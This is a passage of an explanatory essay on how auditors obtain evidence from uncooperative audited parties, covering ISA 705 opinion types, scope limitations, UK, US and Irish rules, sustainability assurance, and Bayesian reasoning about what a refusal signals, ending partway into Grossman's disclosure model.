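# Obtaining sufficient audit evidence from a non-cooperative audited party

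## What an audit promises, and how evidence can be withheld

An audit is an outsider's examination of a statement for people who have to rely on it but cannot check it themselves. In the familiar yearly audit of a company's accounts, the directors publish figures for profit, debts and assets, an accounting firm examines them, and shareholders and lenders read the firm's opinion alongside the figures. Accountants also give opinions on matters other than past financial information, which *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* covers. The standard is issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose rules many countries use as the basis for their own. More recently, outside evaluators have begun to examine what AI developers publish about the risks and safeguards of their systems. In all these cases, the organisation under examination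 holds much of the evidence the examiner needs.

### The maker, the auditor and the reader

An audit involves three parties. The audited party makes a statement and is responsible for its content, the auditor examines it, and the reader uses it to make a decision, such as whether to lend the company money. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one intended reader is someone other than the maker of the statement. A report that only management will read is therefore not assurance, though it may be good consultancy. If the auditor cannot name the actual readers, they must at least be able to identify a typical one, such as an investor. Otherwise, ICAEW points out, the auditor may be unable to tell which criteria suit the engagement.

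Managers know far more about their company than outsiders do, and they often have reasons to make it look good, so outsiders need more than management's word alone. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish audit supervisor's edition of the basic international standard, states that the purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence of intended users in the financial statements. Management still prepares the accounts and is responsible for them. A clean opinion does not give assurance about the company's future or how well its managers run it.

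The weak point in this arrangement is access. The standard addresses this through a "premise" that management acknowledges it must give the auditor all the relevant information it is aware of, anything further the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to people inside the company. But auditing standards impose no duties on management, although company law may, and IAASA states that auditors have no special legal powers, such as a power of search. An auditor can ask for files, insist on getting them, report or resign, but cannot seize them.

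### Assurance, materiality and restatement

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that a statement is free of material error, whether from fraud or an honest mistake. Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence based on less work, and auditors usually word it negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is wrong. For example, if a furniture wholesaler reported €40 million of stock in five warehouses, an auditor giving reasonable assurance would attend stock counts and test the prices, while one giving limited assurance might compare the figure with last year's and question managers about anything odd.

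A glossary by the IAASB (2009) lists only these two levels. Reviews of interim accounts are a common example of limited assurance, and FM magazine's *IAASB proposes revisions to review engagements standard* reports a plan to clarify how such reviews differ from audits. Limited assurance still requires evidence. TaxGuru reproduces an Indian standard on sustainability assurance that covers practitioners who cannot reach even this level. If a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, resign.

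An error is material if it is large or important enough to change what a reader would decide. Suppose the wholesaler reports a profit before tax of €6 million. A €5,000 error in the stationery account would not change anyone's decision, but if €3 million of the stock does not exist, removing it would halve the profit, and a lender would want to know. Under the new international standard on fraud, even a trivial fraud by senior management ordinarily counts as material, because it may put their integrity in doubt. The standard, printed nationally by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants as *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

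IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) calls a material problem's effects pervasive if they are not confined to particular items, if they are confined but make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures fundamental to a reader's understanding. Doubt about the €3 million of stock in one of the wholesaler's warehouses is material but probably not pervasive. Doubt about the stock in all five could well be pervasive, even though stock is a single line in the accounts, if it makes up a large part of the company's assets.

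A restatement is a corrected version of a financial statement that has already been published. If the wholesaler learns two years later that one warehouse stood empty, and republishes the old accounts with €3 million less stock, it has restated them. Restatements are useful for judging auditors because they are one of the few ways outsiders learn that accounts with a clean opinion were wrong. They are an imperfect check because errors that nobody finds don't lead to restatements.

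### How much evidence is enough

Auditors give reasonable assurance when they have what the standards call sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and "appropriate" refers to its quality, meaning that it is relevant and reliable. Better evidence reduces the amount an auditor needs, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, five hundred stock reports from the wholesaler's own computer may be weaker evidence than a morning spent counting sofas.

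Some auditors put the matter in numbers. IAASA mentions such models without prescribing one, and the usual textbook version is a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor passes them. The risk of material misstatement is the chance that they were wrong before the audit began, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the error. Suppose the wholesaler's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the chance of a material error is 20%, the procedures may miss one such error in four (0.05 ÷ 0.20). If that chance rises to 50%, they may miss only one in ten. The auditor judges these percentages rather than measuring them. A refusal to cooperate gives the auditor grounds to think an error more likely, which lowers the acceptable detection risk, but it also removes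 a means of finding the error.

### The four opinions

If the evidence is sufficient and shows no material error, the auditor gives an unmodified, or "clean", opinion. Otherwise the opinion depends on whether the accounts are wrong or merely unverifiable, and on whether the problem is pervasive. The scheme below appears in both IAASA's text and IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*.

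| What the auditor concludes | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong, and there is enough evidence to say so | Qualified opinion: sound "except for the effects of" a named matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts as a whole are wrong |
| There is not enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion: sound "except for the possible effects of" a named matter | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor gives no opinion |

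The word "possible" distinguishes the two qualified opinions here. One auditor has found an error, while the other has only failed to rule one out. Both opinions appear under the same heading, so a reader who skims will miss the difference.

An adverse opinion requires sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. Auditors who cannot get that evidence can only disclaim an opinion or resign, however strong their suspicions. Managers with something serious to hide may therefore be able to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion by hiding it well enough, though investors may not treat a disclaimer as the milder verdict.

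### Which evidence deserves more belief

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) ranks evidence by a series of comparisons: independent outside sources over internal ones, direct knowledge over inference, documents over talk, originals over copies. Put together, and at the cost of some simplification, they give a ladder:

1. What auditors observe, count or recalculate themselves.
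2. Written replies that outsiders send straight to the auditor, such as a bank's letter stating the company's balance. Auditors call these external confirmations.
3. Documents from outsiders that have passed through the company's hands, such as a supplier's invoice in its files.
4. Records that the company produces itself, which deserve more belief where it has effective controls over how staff make and keep them.
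5. Management's oral answers.

Oral answers can be useful and sometimes expose an error, but IAASA warns that inquiry alone ordinarily cannot establish that there is no material misstatement.

The ranking of evidence by reliability has exceptions at every level. Counting the sofas shows that they exist, but not who owns them or what they would sell for. Watching staff carry out a control provides evidence only about that day, and people may behave differently when an auditor is in the room. An outsider who replies in good faith may know nothing about the matter. The rules are also being revised. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and is open for comment until 15 December (IAASB, 2026).

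Evidence is more reliable the further its source is from management, because managers can shape it less easily. This matters most when the client is hostile or evasive. But managers can often block access to the more reliable evidence, for example by locking the warehouse or refusing to let the auditor write to the bank.

### Ways of withholding evidence

Open refusal is the easiest form of non-cooperation to recognise. The fraud standard printed by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants has an appendix of circumstances that may point to fraud, and many of them are forms of obstruction. They include denying the auditor access to records, facilities, employees, key IT staff, customers or suppliers, and not signing a written representation, which is management's confirmation of facts to the auditor. IAASA counts management's refusal to provide a representation as audit evidence in its own right,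 though it is harder to say how much an auditor should infer from it.

Delay is subtler than refusal because the company never says no. It keeps promising the documents for the following week until the accounts are almost due. The same appendix lists unusual delays in providing information and undue time pressure over complex or contentious issues. IAASA does not accept difficulty, time or cost as a valid reason in itself for skipping a procedure that has no alternative, though this rule is hard to apply just before a filing deadline. Delay can also make evidence permanently unavailable, since some electronic records cannot be retrieved after a certain period.

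Managers can also supply documents freely while limiting whom the auditor may ask. They may block a confirmation request to a customer, keep the auditor away from an outside expert whose valuation they relied on, or refuse a private meeting with the board members who oversee them. The files then look complete, but the auditor cannot question the people who could contradict the documents.

Selective supply is harder to spot because the company doesn't refuse any requests. For example, a company may hand over its contracts but leave out the side letters. Checking the items on a list will not reveal what is missing from it. IAASA gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts. Testing the recorded debts would provide no relevant evidence, so the auditor has to examine later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Some doubt remains even then,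 because no auditor can be certain of having received everything.

Redaction occurs late in the process, when the audited party has text removed from the report before publication. The auditor may already have seen the evidence, and redaction lowers only the reader's confidence in the findings. If the audit was meant to give readers confidence, this defeats its purpose.

Management can also forge documents while appearing to cooperate fully. It answers every question, meets every deadline and produces every document, but some of the documents are false. All the other forms of withholding leave a gap, or at least an awkward moment that an experienced auditor might notice, but forged documents fill the gap. Auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and IAASA states that they are neither trained nor expected to be experts in authentication. Under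 the new fraud standard, they must investigate if they come across warning signs, such as duplicated serial numbers, unfamiliar fonts, or a file last edited after its supposed completion, but they don't have to run procedures designed to look for such signs.

Collusion makes this worse. If a customer or a bank employee takes part in the scheme, false evidence can come from the sources auditors have most reason to believe. This is worse than missing evidence, because an auditor who meets a refusal can qualify or disclaim the opinion, while one who is deceived by a good forgery believes the evidence is sufficient and signs a clean opinion. Famous accounting scandals have followed this pattern. Listening to people inside the company who know the evidence is false is a partial defence, and the IAASB (2025) now requires auditors to obtain an understanding of a company's whistleblower programme.

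### Accident and choice

A scope limitation is any inability to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence. IAASA separates limitations that managers impose from those that arise in other ways, such as when a company has lost its records, a government has seized them indefinitely, or the company appointed the auditor too late to watch the stock count. The cause makes no difference in the table of opinions. The wholesaler's auditor cannot verify the stock whether fire destroyed the records or the finance director locked them away.

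The reason evidence is missing does affect how the auditor judges everything else. A fire that destroys a ledger normally has nothing to do with what the ledger contained, but a manager who withholds one probably knows what is in it and may be withholding it for that reason. A limit that management imposes may therefore lead auditors to reassess the risk of fraud across the whole audit and to consider whether they should continue at all. The distinction is less clear in practice, because someone may set a fire to destroy evidence, and managers sometimes refuse for legitimate reasons, such as a lawyer's advice or a real trade secret.

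A blocked procedure need not lead to a modified opinion. There is no scope limitation if the auditor can obtain sufficient appropriate evidence through what the standards call alternative procedures. The wholesaler's auditor, shut out of the year-end count, might count the stock in February and work backwards through deliveries and sales. In the rare cases where factors outside the auditor's control block an essential procedure, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), the Australian version of the basic standard, requires the auditor to use a suitable substitute if possible and to justify in the audit file how it meets the original aim. But the February count depends on delivery and sales records kept by the same management, so it will not provide reliable evidence if those records are false.

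Any auditor of an unwilling party, whether the subject is a warehouse or the safety of an AI system, must therefore ask whether other evidence can replace what is missing without relying on the people who withheld it. If it can't, the auditor must decide what they can honestly say.

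## What auditing rules require when management withholds evidence

Paragraphs 11 to 14 of International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705, the source of the table of opinions, give auditors a procedure for limits that management imposes after they have accepted an audit. The wording is the same in IAASA's Irish edition and in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705* (2016), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues for British auditors.

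Suppose a shipping company has assets of €100 million, of which €8 million is in an account at a foreign bank. The finance director forbids the auditor to ask the bank to confirm the balance. The auditor treats any error above €1 million as material, so the account is large enough to contain a material error. In a second version, the account holds €60 million of the €100 million.

### From the refusal to the opinion

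The auditor first asks management to lift the ban. For blocked confirmation requests, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2022) also requires the auditor to ask for the reason and look for evidence that it is valid and reasonable. Managers commonly say that the company is in a lawsuit or negotiation with the other party and that a badly timed letter could do harm. If there is a lawsuit, the company can show the auditor the court papers. If the auditor writes to the bank without management's permission, the bank may not reply, because some outside parties answer only requests that management has authorised.

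If management still refuses, the auditor takes the matter to "those charged with governance", usually the board or its audit committee. This can be effective because independent directors can overrule a finance director. The auditor can skip this step if all of those people also manage the company, since none of them is independent. An auditor who expects to modify the opinion must also show the board the proposed wording, so the directors can see what shareholders will read while there is still time to supply the evidence.

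The auditor must also determine whether other evidence would be sufficient. If it would, there is no scope limitation, because the auditor has enough evidence to give an opinion on the accounts. The shipping company's auditor might watch an employee log in to the bank's website, or trace payments from the account to suppliers and ask whether they received them. For money that customers owe, IAASA suggests checking later receipts and shipping documents. Cash is harder to verify because few outsiders other than the bank know the balance.

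Sometimes the auditor must have a reply from an outside party, such as a bank, and IAASA states that alternative procedures cannot then provide the evidence. The guidance to ISA 505 gives the examples of information that exists only outside the company and a risk of fraud that prevents the auditor from relying on evidence from inside it. If management unreasonably refuses to let the auditor contact the outside party, that may be a sign of fraud, so the refusal can cast doubt on the company records the auditor would have used instead.

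If the evidence is still missing, the opinion depends on how much of the accounts it could affect. An auditor would probably call an unverified €8 million material but not pervasive, and would qualify the opinion. An unverified €60 million is a substantial proportion of the accounts, so a qualification would not convey how serious the problem is. ISA 705 sets no percentage at which the effect becomes pervasive. One model report in its appendix disclaims an opinion over a single investment worth more than 90% of a group's net assets, so auditors have to use their judgement for a wide range of smaller amounts.

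An account's share of total assets can also understate its importance. If the shipping company owes €95 million, its net worth is only €5 million, and it would be insolvent without the €8 million in the bank. An auditor could then reasonably treat the smaller account as pervasive too.

When the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before leaving, they must tell the board about any misstatements they found that would have led to a modified opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may complete the work as far as possible, publish a disclaimer that explains the limit to shareholders, and then leave. In some places the law does not let auditors leave, for example if they audit a public body or are appointed for a fixed period.

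The table follows the shipping company through each branch, assuming that the auditor finds no other problems.

| What happens | The account holds €8 million | The account holds €60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Management or the board lifts the ban, and the bank confirms the balance | Clean opinion | Clean opinion |
| The ban stays, but other evidence is sufficient | Clean opinion | Clean opinion |
| The ban stays, other evidence falls short, and the audit is at an early stage | Qualified opinion, for the possible effects | Withdrawal, after a report to the board on any errors found |
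| The same, but the audit is nearly complete | Qualified opinion, for the possible effects | Usually a disclaimer with reasons, perhaps followed by withdrawal |
| The same, but the law forbids withdrawal | Qualified opinion, for the possible effects | Disclaimer with reasons |
| The ban is lifted, the bank replies that the account is empty, and management will not correct the accounts | Qualified opinion, for the actual effects | Adverse opinion |

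### Why a disclaimer covers the whole of the accounts

An auditor who disclaims an opinion over the €60 million cannot give a clean opinion on other items in the same report, even if the auditor is quite sure that the company's ships exist and its loans are correct. Paragraph 15 of ISA 705 forbids this because it would contradict the disclaimer. The rule also makes practical sense because the parts of a set of accounts depend on each other. If the €60 million was never in the bank, the revenue that supposedly produced it may be false too. A company could also quote the favourable opinion and leave out the rest.

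IAASA applies the same thinking to the rest of the report. The auditor must write that they "were engaged to audit" the accounts, since they cannot say they audited them. They must explain why they could not get the evidence. They must normally leave out the section on key audit matters, which describes the most significant issues in the audit, because detail about other issues could make the rest of the figures look more credible than they are. However, Irish law requires auditors of certain companies, including listed ones, to report key audit matters even when they disclaim an opinion.

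One exception arises when an auditor is appointed too late to see the opening stock count and cannot judge the year's profit, but can verify the assets and debts at year end. The auditor can then disclaim an opinion on the profit and cash flows and give a clean opinion on the closing position, because they have not disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

The ban on partial opinions keeps useful information from readers. A bank that has lent against the ships would like to know that the auditor inspected them, but a disclaimer omits this. The standard-setters evidently think false reassurance is the greater danger. That seems right for accounts whose figures all feed into one total, but less obviously right for statements made up of separate claims.

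### Limits agreed in advance, and the letter at the end

Managers might try to avoid the procedure by writing the limit into the contract. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026) largely prevents this. If the auditor believes a proposed limit will lead to a disclaimer, they must not accept the work as an audit unless the law requires them to. They must also refuse if management will not acknowledge its duty to provide information and access. The shipping company therefore could not hire an auditor on the condition that nobody contacts the bank about the €60 million.

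The rule is weaker for the €8 million because it applies only if the auditor expects to disclaim an opinion. An auditor who expects to qualify the opinion instead may accept the limit. Management's promise of unrestricted access covers people within the company but doesn't mention its bank.

Management may ask partway through to replace the audit with a review, which gives only limited assurance. The auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification. For example, under the guidance to ISA 210, a company lacks one if it wants a review because its auditor cannot verify what customers owe and is about to qualify or disclaim the opinion. If the auditor refuses the change and management will not let the audit continue, the auditor must withdraw where possible and determine whether they must tell the board, the owners or a regulator.

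At the end of the audit, management signs a letter of written representations. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), management must confirm in this letter that it has met its responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all the information and access it agreed to give, and recorded every transaction. If management does not provide these confirmations, or if doubts about its integrity make them unreliable, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, regardless of the size of any particular balance. IAASA reasons that an auditor cannot conclude from other evidence alone that they have received everything, so the doubt affects the accounts as a whole.

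This rule could require a disclaimer of opinion in the €8 million case. Suppose the finance director signs a letter stating that the auditor received everything they asked for, although both of them know about the ban. The auditor must try to resolve the contradiction and, if that fails, reconsider how far to trust management. If the auditor no longer trusts management enough to rely on the letter, they must disclaim an opinion, even though the account is only 8% of assets.

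A finance director who writes the ban into the letter as an exception might avoid an automatic disclaimer. IAASA gives the example of a letter stating that management has provided everything except information destroyed in a fire. The auditor still considers how the loss affects the opinion, but no automatic disclaimer follows because management has provided a reliable letter. An auditor could reasonably be stricter about a deliberate ban than about a fire.

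IAASA allows management to confirm matters "to the best of its knowledge and belief", provided that the auditor has found no evidence to the contrary. New managers cannot refuse to sign on the grounds that they joined after the year began.

A dishonest manager can easily sign a false representation letter. IAASA accepts that a representation is never sufficient evidence by itself, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the other work the auditor must do. The letter is more useful when management hesitates, because a cautious executive's refusal to sign may be the auditor's first sign of a serious problem.

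### The United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, puts less emphasis on withdrawal. Under its *AS 3105* (2017), an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, whereas ISA 705 makes a disclaimer the fallback in the €60 million case.

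The PCAOB also bars auditors from softening their reports in certain ways. A qualified opinion must refer to the possible effects on the accounts, because "except for the limitation on our work" would describe the auditor's difficulties and not the figures. The auditor must explain the limitation in the audit report, not leave it to the company's notes. An auditor who believes that the accounts are materially wrong may not use a disclaimer to avoid saying so. An auditor who does disclaim an opinion should not list the procedures performed, since a long list could distract readers from the lack of an opinion.

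AS 3105 distinguishes missing evidence from uncertainty about the future. Conclusive evidence about the outcome of a pending court case does not exist yet, so the auditor assesses whether the available evidence supports management's estimate. If relevant evidence exists or once existed, but the auditor cannot get it because of a management restriction or the company's record retention policy, the gap is a scope limitation, even if the company deletes its files routinely.

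A client may ask for an opinion on the balance sheet alone. This is not a scope limitation as long as the auditor has full access to the information behind the balance sheet and can carry out every necessary procedure. Although an auditor may accept this narrower engagement, an opinion on the full financial statements still requires sufficient evidence for all of them.

PCAOB's *AI 23*, an auditing interpretation that deals with stock counts and customers' debts, lets the auditor's report omit a blocked procedure if alternative procedures supply the missing evidence. A clean opinion therefore shows that the auditor believed they had enough evidence, not that management cooperated.

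Under Topic 1.E of the Staff Accounting Bulletins, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which receives listed companies' accounts, do not accept accounts with an opinion qualified for scope, because the auditor could not carry out all the procedures needed to support an opinion. If the shipping company were listed in New York, an "except for" opinion over the €8 million would therefore leave it without acceptable annual accounts. It would have to let the auditor write to the bank or find other sufficient evidence. This rule probably does more to give auditors access to evidence than any wording in an auditing standard, but it works only because the SEC can reject the filing and listed companies have much to lose from missing one.

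When an auditor of a listed company resigns, is dismissed or declines to stand again, the company must announce it within four business days under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K. It must disclose recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit that were serious enough to affect the auditor's report if left unresolved. It must also disclose certain warnings, including one that the auditor can no longer rely on management's representations. If there was no such disagreement or warning, the company need not explain why the auditor left. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether they agree with the company's account, and the company files it publicly.

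Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 adds duties when the auditor finds signs of an illegal act. The auditor must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must also report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company fails to take proper action, and the auditor expects this failure to lead to a modified report or a resignation. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive in that time, the auditor must send their own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if they resign.

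The finance director's ban alone would not bring the auditor to that last stage, because the auditor must first conclude that an illegal act has materially affected the accounts. A manager who hides the evidence well may prevent the auditor from reaching that conclusion, so Section 10A is more effective against fraud that auditors uncover than against obstruction that keeps them from uncovering it.

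### The United Kingdom

British company law puts duties on management directly. *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives an auditor access "at all times" to the company's books and the right to demand the information and explanations they think necessary. Directors, employees and anyone who holds the company's books must answer. Refusing or delaying an answer is an offence unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction. The auditor's right to information does not cover legally privileged documents, and the law does not list the company's bank among those who must answer.

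Lying to an auditor is a more serious offence than refusing to answer. Section 501, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a materially misleading, false or deceptive statement to an auditor who is entitled to the information. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, compared with a £1,000 fine for failing to answer, so a finance director with something to hide risks a much lighter penalty by staying silent.

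Even people who lie to auditors may have little to fear in practice. ICAEW's opinion article *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* argues that sections 499 to 501 were flawed from the start and are not successfully enforced, citing the absence of successful cases after recent scandals. The scandals suggest that the offence does not deter enough people, though the absence of cases alone would not show this, since an effective deterrent would also produce none.

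Other British rules put the problem on the public record. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) explain that section 498 requires an auditor to report a failure to get all the information they need. Under section 519, an auditor who leaves a listed company, bank or insurer must always give the company a statement of reasons. The company must send it to shareholders within 14 days or ask a court to block it as needless publicity for defamatory matter. The auditor sends a copy to the public companies register unless they hear of such an application. Auditors of other companies can leave without giving reasons in some cases, such as at the end of their term.

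Section 522, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Companies Act 2006* (2006), also requires the auditor to send the statement to the audit authority at the same time as to the company, and makes failing to do so an offence. A company that persuades a court to block the statement's circulation therefore cannot keep the reasons from the authority.

These rights are useless if the auditor never asks for evidence. When the FRC (2023) tightened the British version of ISA 505, it cited recent enforcement findings, and ICAEW's *Updating and enhancing external audit confirmations* reports that some audit firms had not tried to obtain confirmations. The FRC also banned negative confirmations, in which the auditor treats silence as agreement. IAASA's 2022 text still lets auditors rely on them alone for large numbers of small, similar balances if the risk is low, the company's controls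 work, the auditor expects very few errors, and there is no reason to think that recipients will ignore the letters. The British ban seems sensible where management may be obstructive, since recipients who don't reply may simply not have opened the letter.

### Whom resignation protects

The right to resign arguably protects the auditor more than the report's readers. An auditor who resigns leaves a difficult client and avoids signing a report that might lead to a lawsuit, while shareholders are left with unaudited accounts and perhaps no explanation.

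ISA 705 gives this objection some support. If a fire destroys the records of the €60 million account, management has not imposed a limit, so the auditor disclaims an opinion and gives the reason in the published report. If the finance director locks the same records away, the auditor must instead withdraw where practicable, and there may be no report. Readers may therefore learn less about a company that hid its records than about one that lost them. The auditor must tell the board about any errors the auditor found, but some board members may have approved the ban. ISA 705 leaves any duty to tell owners or regulators to other professional, legal or regulatory rules, such as the Irish ones that IAASA adds to its edition.

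Auditors can report management's obstruction in a disclaimer before they leave, as the PCAOB's preference for a disclaimer shows. They can do this even when they distrust management, because a disclaimer does not vouch for anything in the accounts and an auditor needs little help from management to write that they could not get the evidence. Some defend withdrawal on the grounds that an auditor cannot work with managers they distrust, and IAASA accepts that the risk of misrepresentation may be so great that nobody can conduct an audit.

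A better defence is that the threat to leave gives auditors leverage. A company that must publish audited accounts would have to find a replacement, who would want to know why the last auditor left. The threat is strong if the departure would be public and awkward, but much weaker if the company could describe it as a routine change. It also stops helping readers of the accounts once the auditor has left.

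The notices that the law requires are therefore important. In Ireland, auditors must generally tell IAASA within one month that they have left and why, even if they have nothing to report to shareholders or creditors. In Australia, under the guidance in AUASB's *ASA 210*, a limit imposed by management may breach the legal duty to give auditors access. Auditors there must report suspected breaches of company law to the corporate regulator, and the auditor of a public company also needs that regulator's consent to resign. British and Irish auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers must tell the relevant authority, while still in office, about anything that may lead them to modify their opinion or refuse to give one.

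The objection is right about ISA 705 on its own, at least in the €60 million case. In the €8 million case, the auditor would normally stay and publish a qualified opinion. Where the law requires departing auditors to give their reasons publicly, readers may learn as much from a resignation as from a disclaimer, if auditors write frankly. A notice sent only to a regulator helps readers if the regulator acts on it.

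### Claims outside the accounts

ISAE 3000, the assurance standard for claims other than past financial information, takes much the same approach. Practitioners, the people who carry out the work, must not agree in advance to a limit on their work if they believe it will force them to disclaim a conclusion, unless the law requires them to agree. If alternative procedures cannot supply the missing evidence, the practitioner qualifies the conclusion, disclaims it or withdraws. International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000, which the IAASB published in 2024, follows this approach for reports on matters such as emissions and working conditions. The standard applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

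ISAE 3000 leaves more to the practitioner's judgement than the auditing standards do. If management will not sign a representation, the practitioner must discuss the refusal, reconsider management's integrity and decide what this means for the conclusion, but a disclaimer is not automatic. It also lets the practitioner choose freely between a disclaimer and withdrawal, whereas ISA 705 sets an order of preference. For limited assurance, a restriction known in advance affects whether the engagement has a rational purpose, since readers may learn almost nothing from a little work on evidence chosen by management.

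Access can be harder too, because the organisation that hires the practitioner may not hold the evidence. If the shipping company reports the emissions of vessels it charters from others, the fuel logs may belong to shipowners who never agreed to an examination. The company can ask for the logs, but it may have no right to insist, and the practitioner usually has none. The practitioner can therefore face a scope limitation even if the shipping company cooperates fully.

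Assurance on non-financial matters differs most from a company audit in what happens after a resignation. Some laws require outside assurance of this kind, as the EU does for very large online platforms, but many organisations commission it voluntarily. The statutory notices for company auditors generally do not cover this work, and a confidentiality clause may stop the practitioner from saying why they left. If the practitioner examining the emissions figure resigns because the company withheld its fuel records, the company can publish the figure without an assurance report, and readers may never learn that anyone tried to check it.

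## What missing evidence tells an auditor: theory and experiments

An auditor can follow every step the rules require after a refusal and still not know how worried to be. The audit risk formula shows how much losing a procedure raises audit risk. Probability theory and economic research on why people withhold information can help auditors judge how much of a warning sign the refusal itself is.

### The cost of losing a procedure

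A fuller version of the formula splits the risk of material misstatement into two parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk, as before, is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too.

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's auditor puts the inherent risk for stock at 25% and the control risk at 20%. The stock figure then has a 5% chance of being materially wrong. The auditor wants an audit risk of 1%, so the audit procedures can miss at most 20% of material errors. The auditor plans to count the sofas, which would miss 40% of material errors, and to trace later sales back to the stock records, which would miss 50%. If the two procedures fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss 20% of material errors (0.40 ×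 0.50), which just meets the limit.

If management then locks the warehouse, the auditor can rely only on tracing, which misses half of all errors, and the audit risk rises to 2.5%. If the auditor also treats the refusal as a warning and raises the estimated chance of a material error from 5% to 24% (derived in the next part), the audit risk rises to 12%.

| Situation | Risk of material misstatement | Detection risk | Audit risk |
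|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor counts the stock and traces sales | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Management blocks the count, and the auditor reads nothing into it | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Management blocks the count, and the auditor takes it as a warning | 24% | 50% | 12% |

To bring the last figure back to 1%, the procedures together can miss at most one error in 24. Tracing misses half, so the procedure that replaces the count can miss at most one in twelve. The count would have missed almost five in twelve. The auditor therefore needs a procedure far better than the one management blocked, and would probably have planned to use one from the start if it had been available at a reasonable price.

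Even 12% may be too low, because tracing will miss invented sofas if the sales records are false too. The refusal also gives the auditor reason to doubt the company's checks. If the manager who locked the warehouse can override them, the control risk is close to 100% and the risk of material misstatement is about 25%. This is close to the 24% in the table, but the auditor shouldn't add the two adjustments, since both come from the same refusal.

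Audit risk also differs slightly from the number a reader wants, which is the share of clean opinions that are wrong. In the last row, 24 of every 100 companies have misstated accounts, and half of those escape detection. An auditor who signed regardless would pass 12 wrong sets of accounts and 76 sound ones, so almost 14% of the clean opinions would be wrong.

### A refusal as evidence

The 24% comes from Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that 5% of companies have materially misstated accounts, and that management refuses a key request in 60% of those companies but in only 10% of companies with sound accounts. Out of 1,000 companies, 50 have misstated accounts and 30 of them refuse. The other 950 have sound accounts and 95 of them refuse. The auditor meets 125 refusals, and 30 of them, or 24%, come from companies with misstated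 accounts. As a formula:

P(misstated, given a refusal) = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

The refusal raises the probability of a material error almost fivefold, yet three-quarters of the companies that refuse have no material error. This is a good argument for the rule that an adverse opinion needs evidence of an actual error.

The result depends heavily on how often honest companies refuse:

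| Share of sound companies that refuse | Chance that a company that refuses has misstated accounts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 5% |

In the bottom row, honest and dishonest companies refuse equally often, so a refusal leaves the auditor's estimate at the initial 5%. Dishonest managers therefore benefit from other people's caution. If lawyers throughout an industry tell every client to keep outsiders away from the files, a refusal doesn't distinguish a company with something to hide from the rest.

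The starting probability matters too. At the original refusal rates, a refusal would raise the probability of misstatement to just under 6% if 1% of companies had misstated accounts, and to 60% if 20% did. An auditor who already has doubts should therefore react much more strongly to the same refusal.

Auditors have to guess these percentages, such as 60% and 10%, but they can improve their estimate of the chance of misstatement by asking management why it refused, as the standard on confirmations requires. Suppose that 76 of the 95 sound companies that refuse can prove a good reason, such as a lawsuit, but only 6 of the 30 misstated ones can. The chance of misstatement is then 6 in 82, or about 7%, for companies with proof and 24 in 43, or about 56%, for those without it, compared with 24% for all companies that refuse.

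Cooperation is evidence as well. In the same example, 875 companies hand over what the auditor asks for, and 20 of them have misstated accounts, so cooperation lowers the probability of misstatement from 5% to 2.3%. Some of those 20 may have forged what they handed over, so the auditor still has to examine it.

### Why silence can mean the worst

The calculation so far treats the refusal rates as fixed. But those rates may change if managers know that auditors and investors distrust silence, because the honest ones then have a reason to speak up. Two economists worked out the consequences in 1981.

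Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, but cannot lie. Grossman argued that a sensible buyer will treat a box without a label as empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. By the same logic, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

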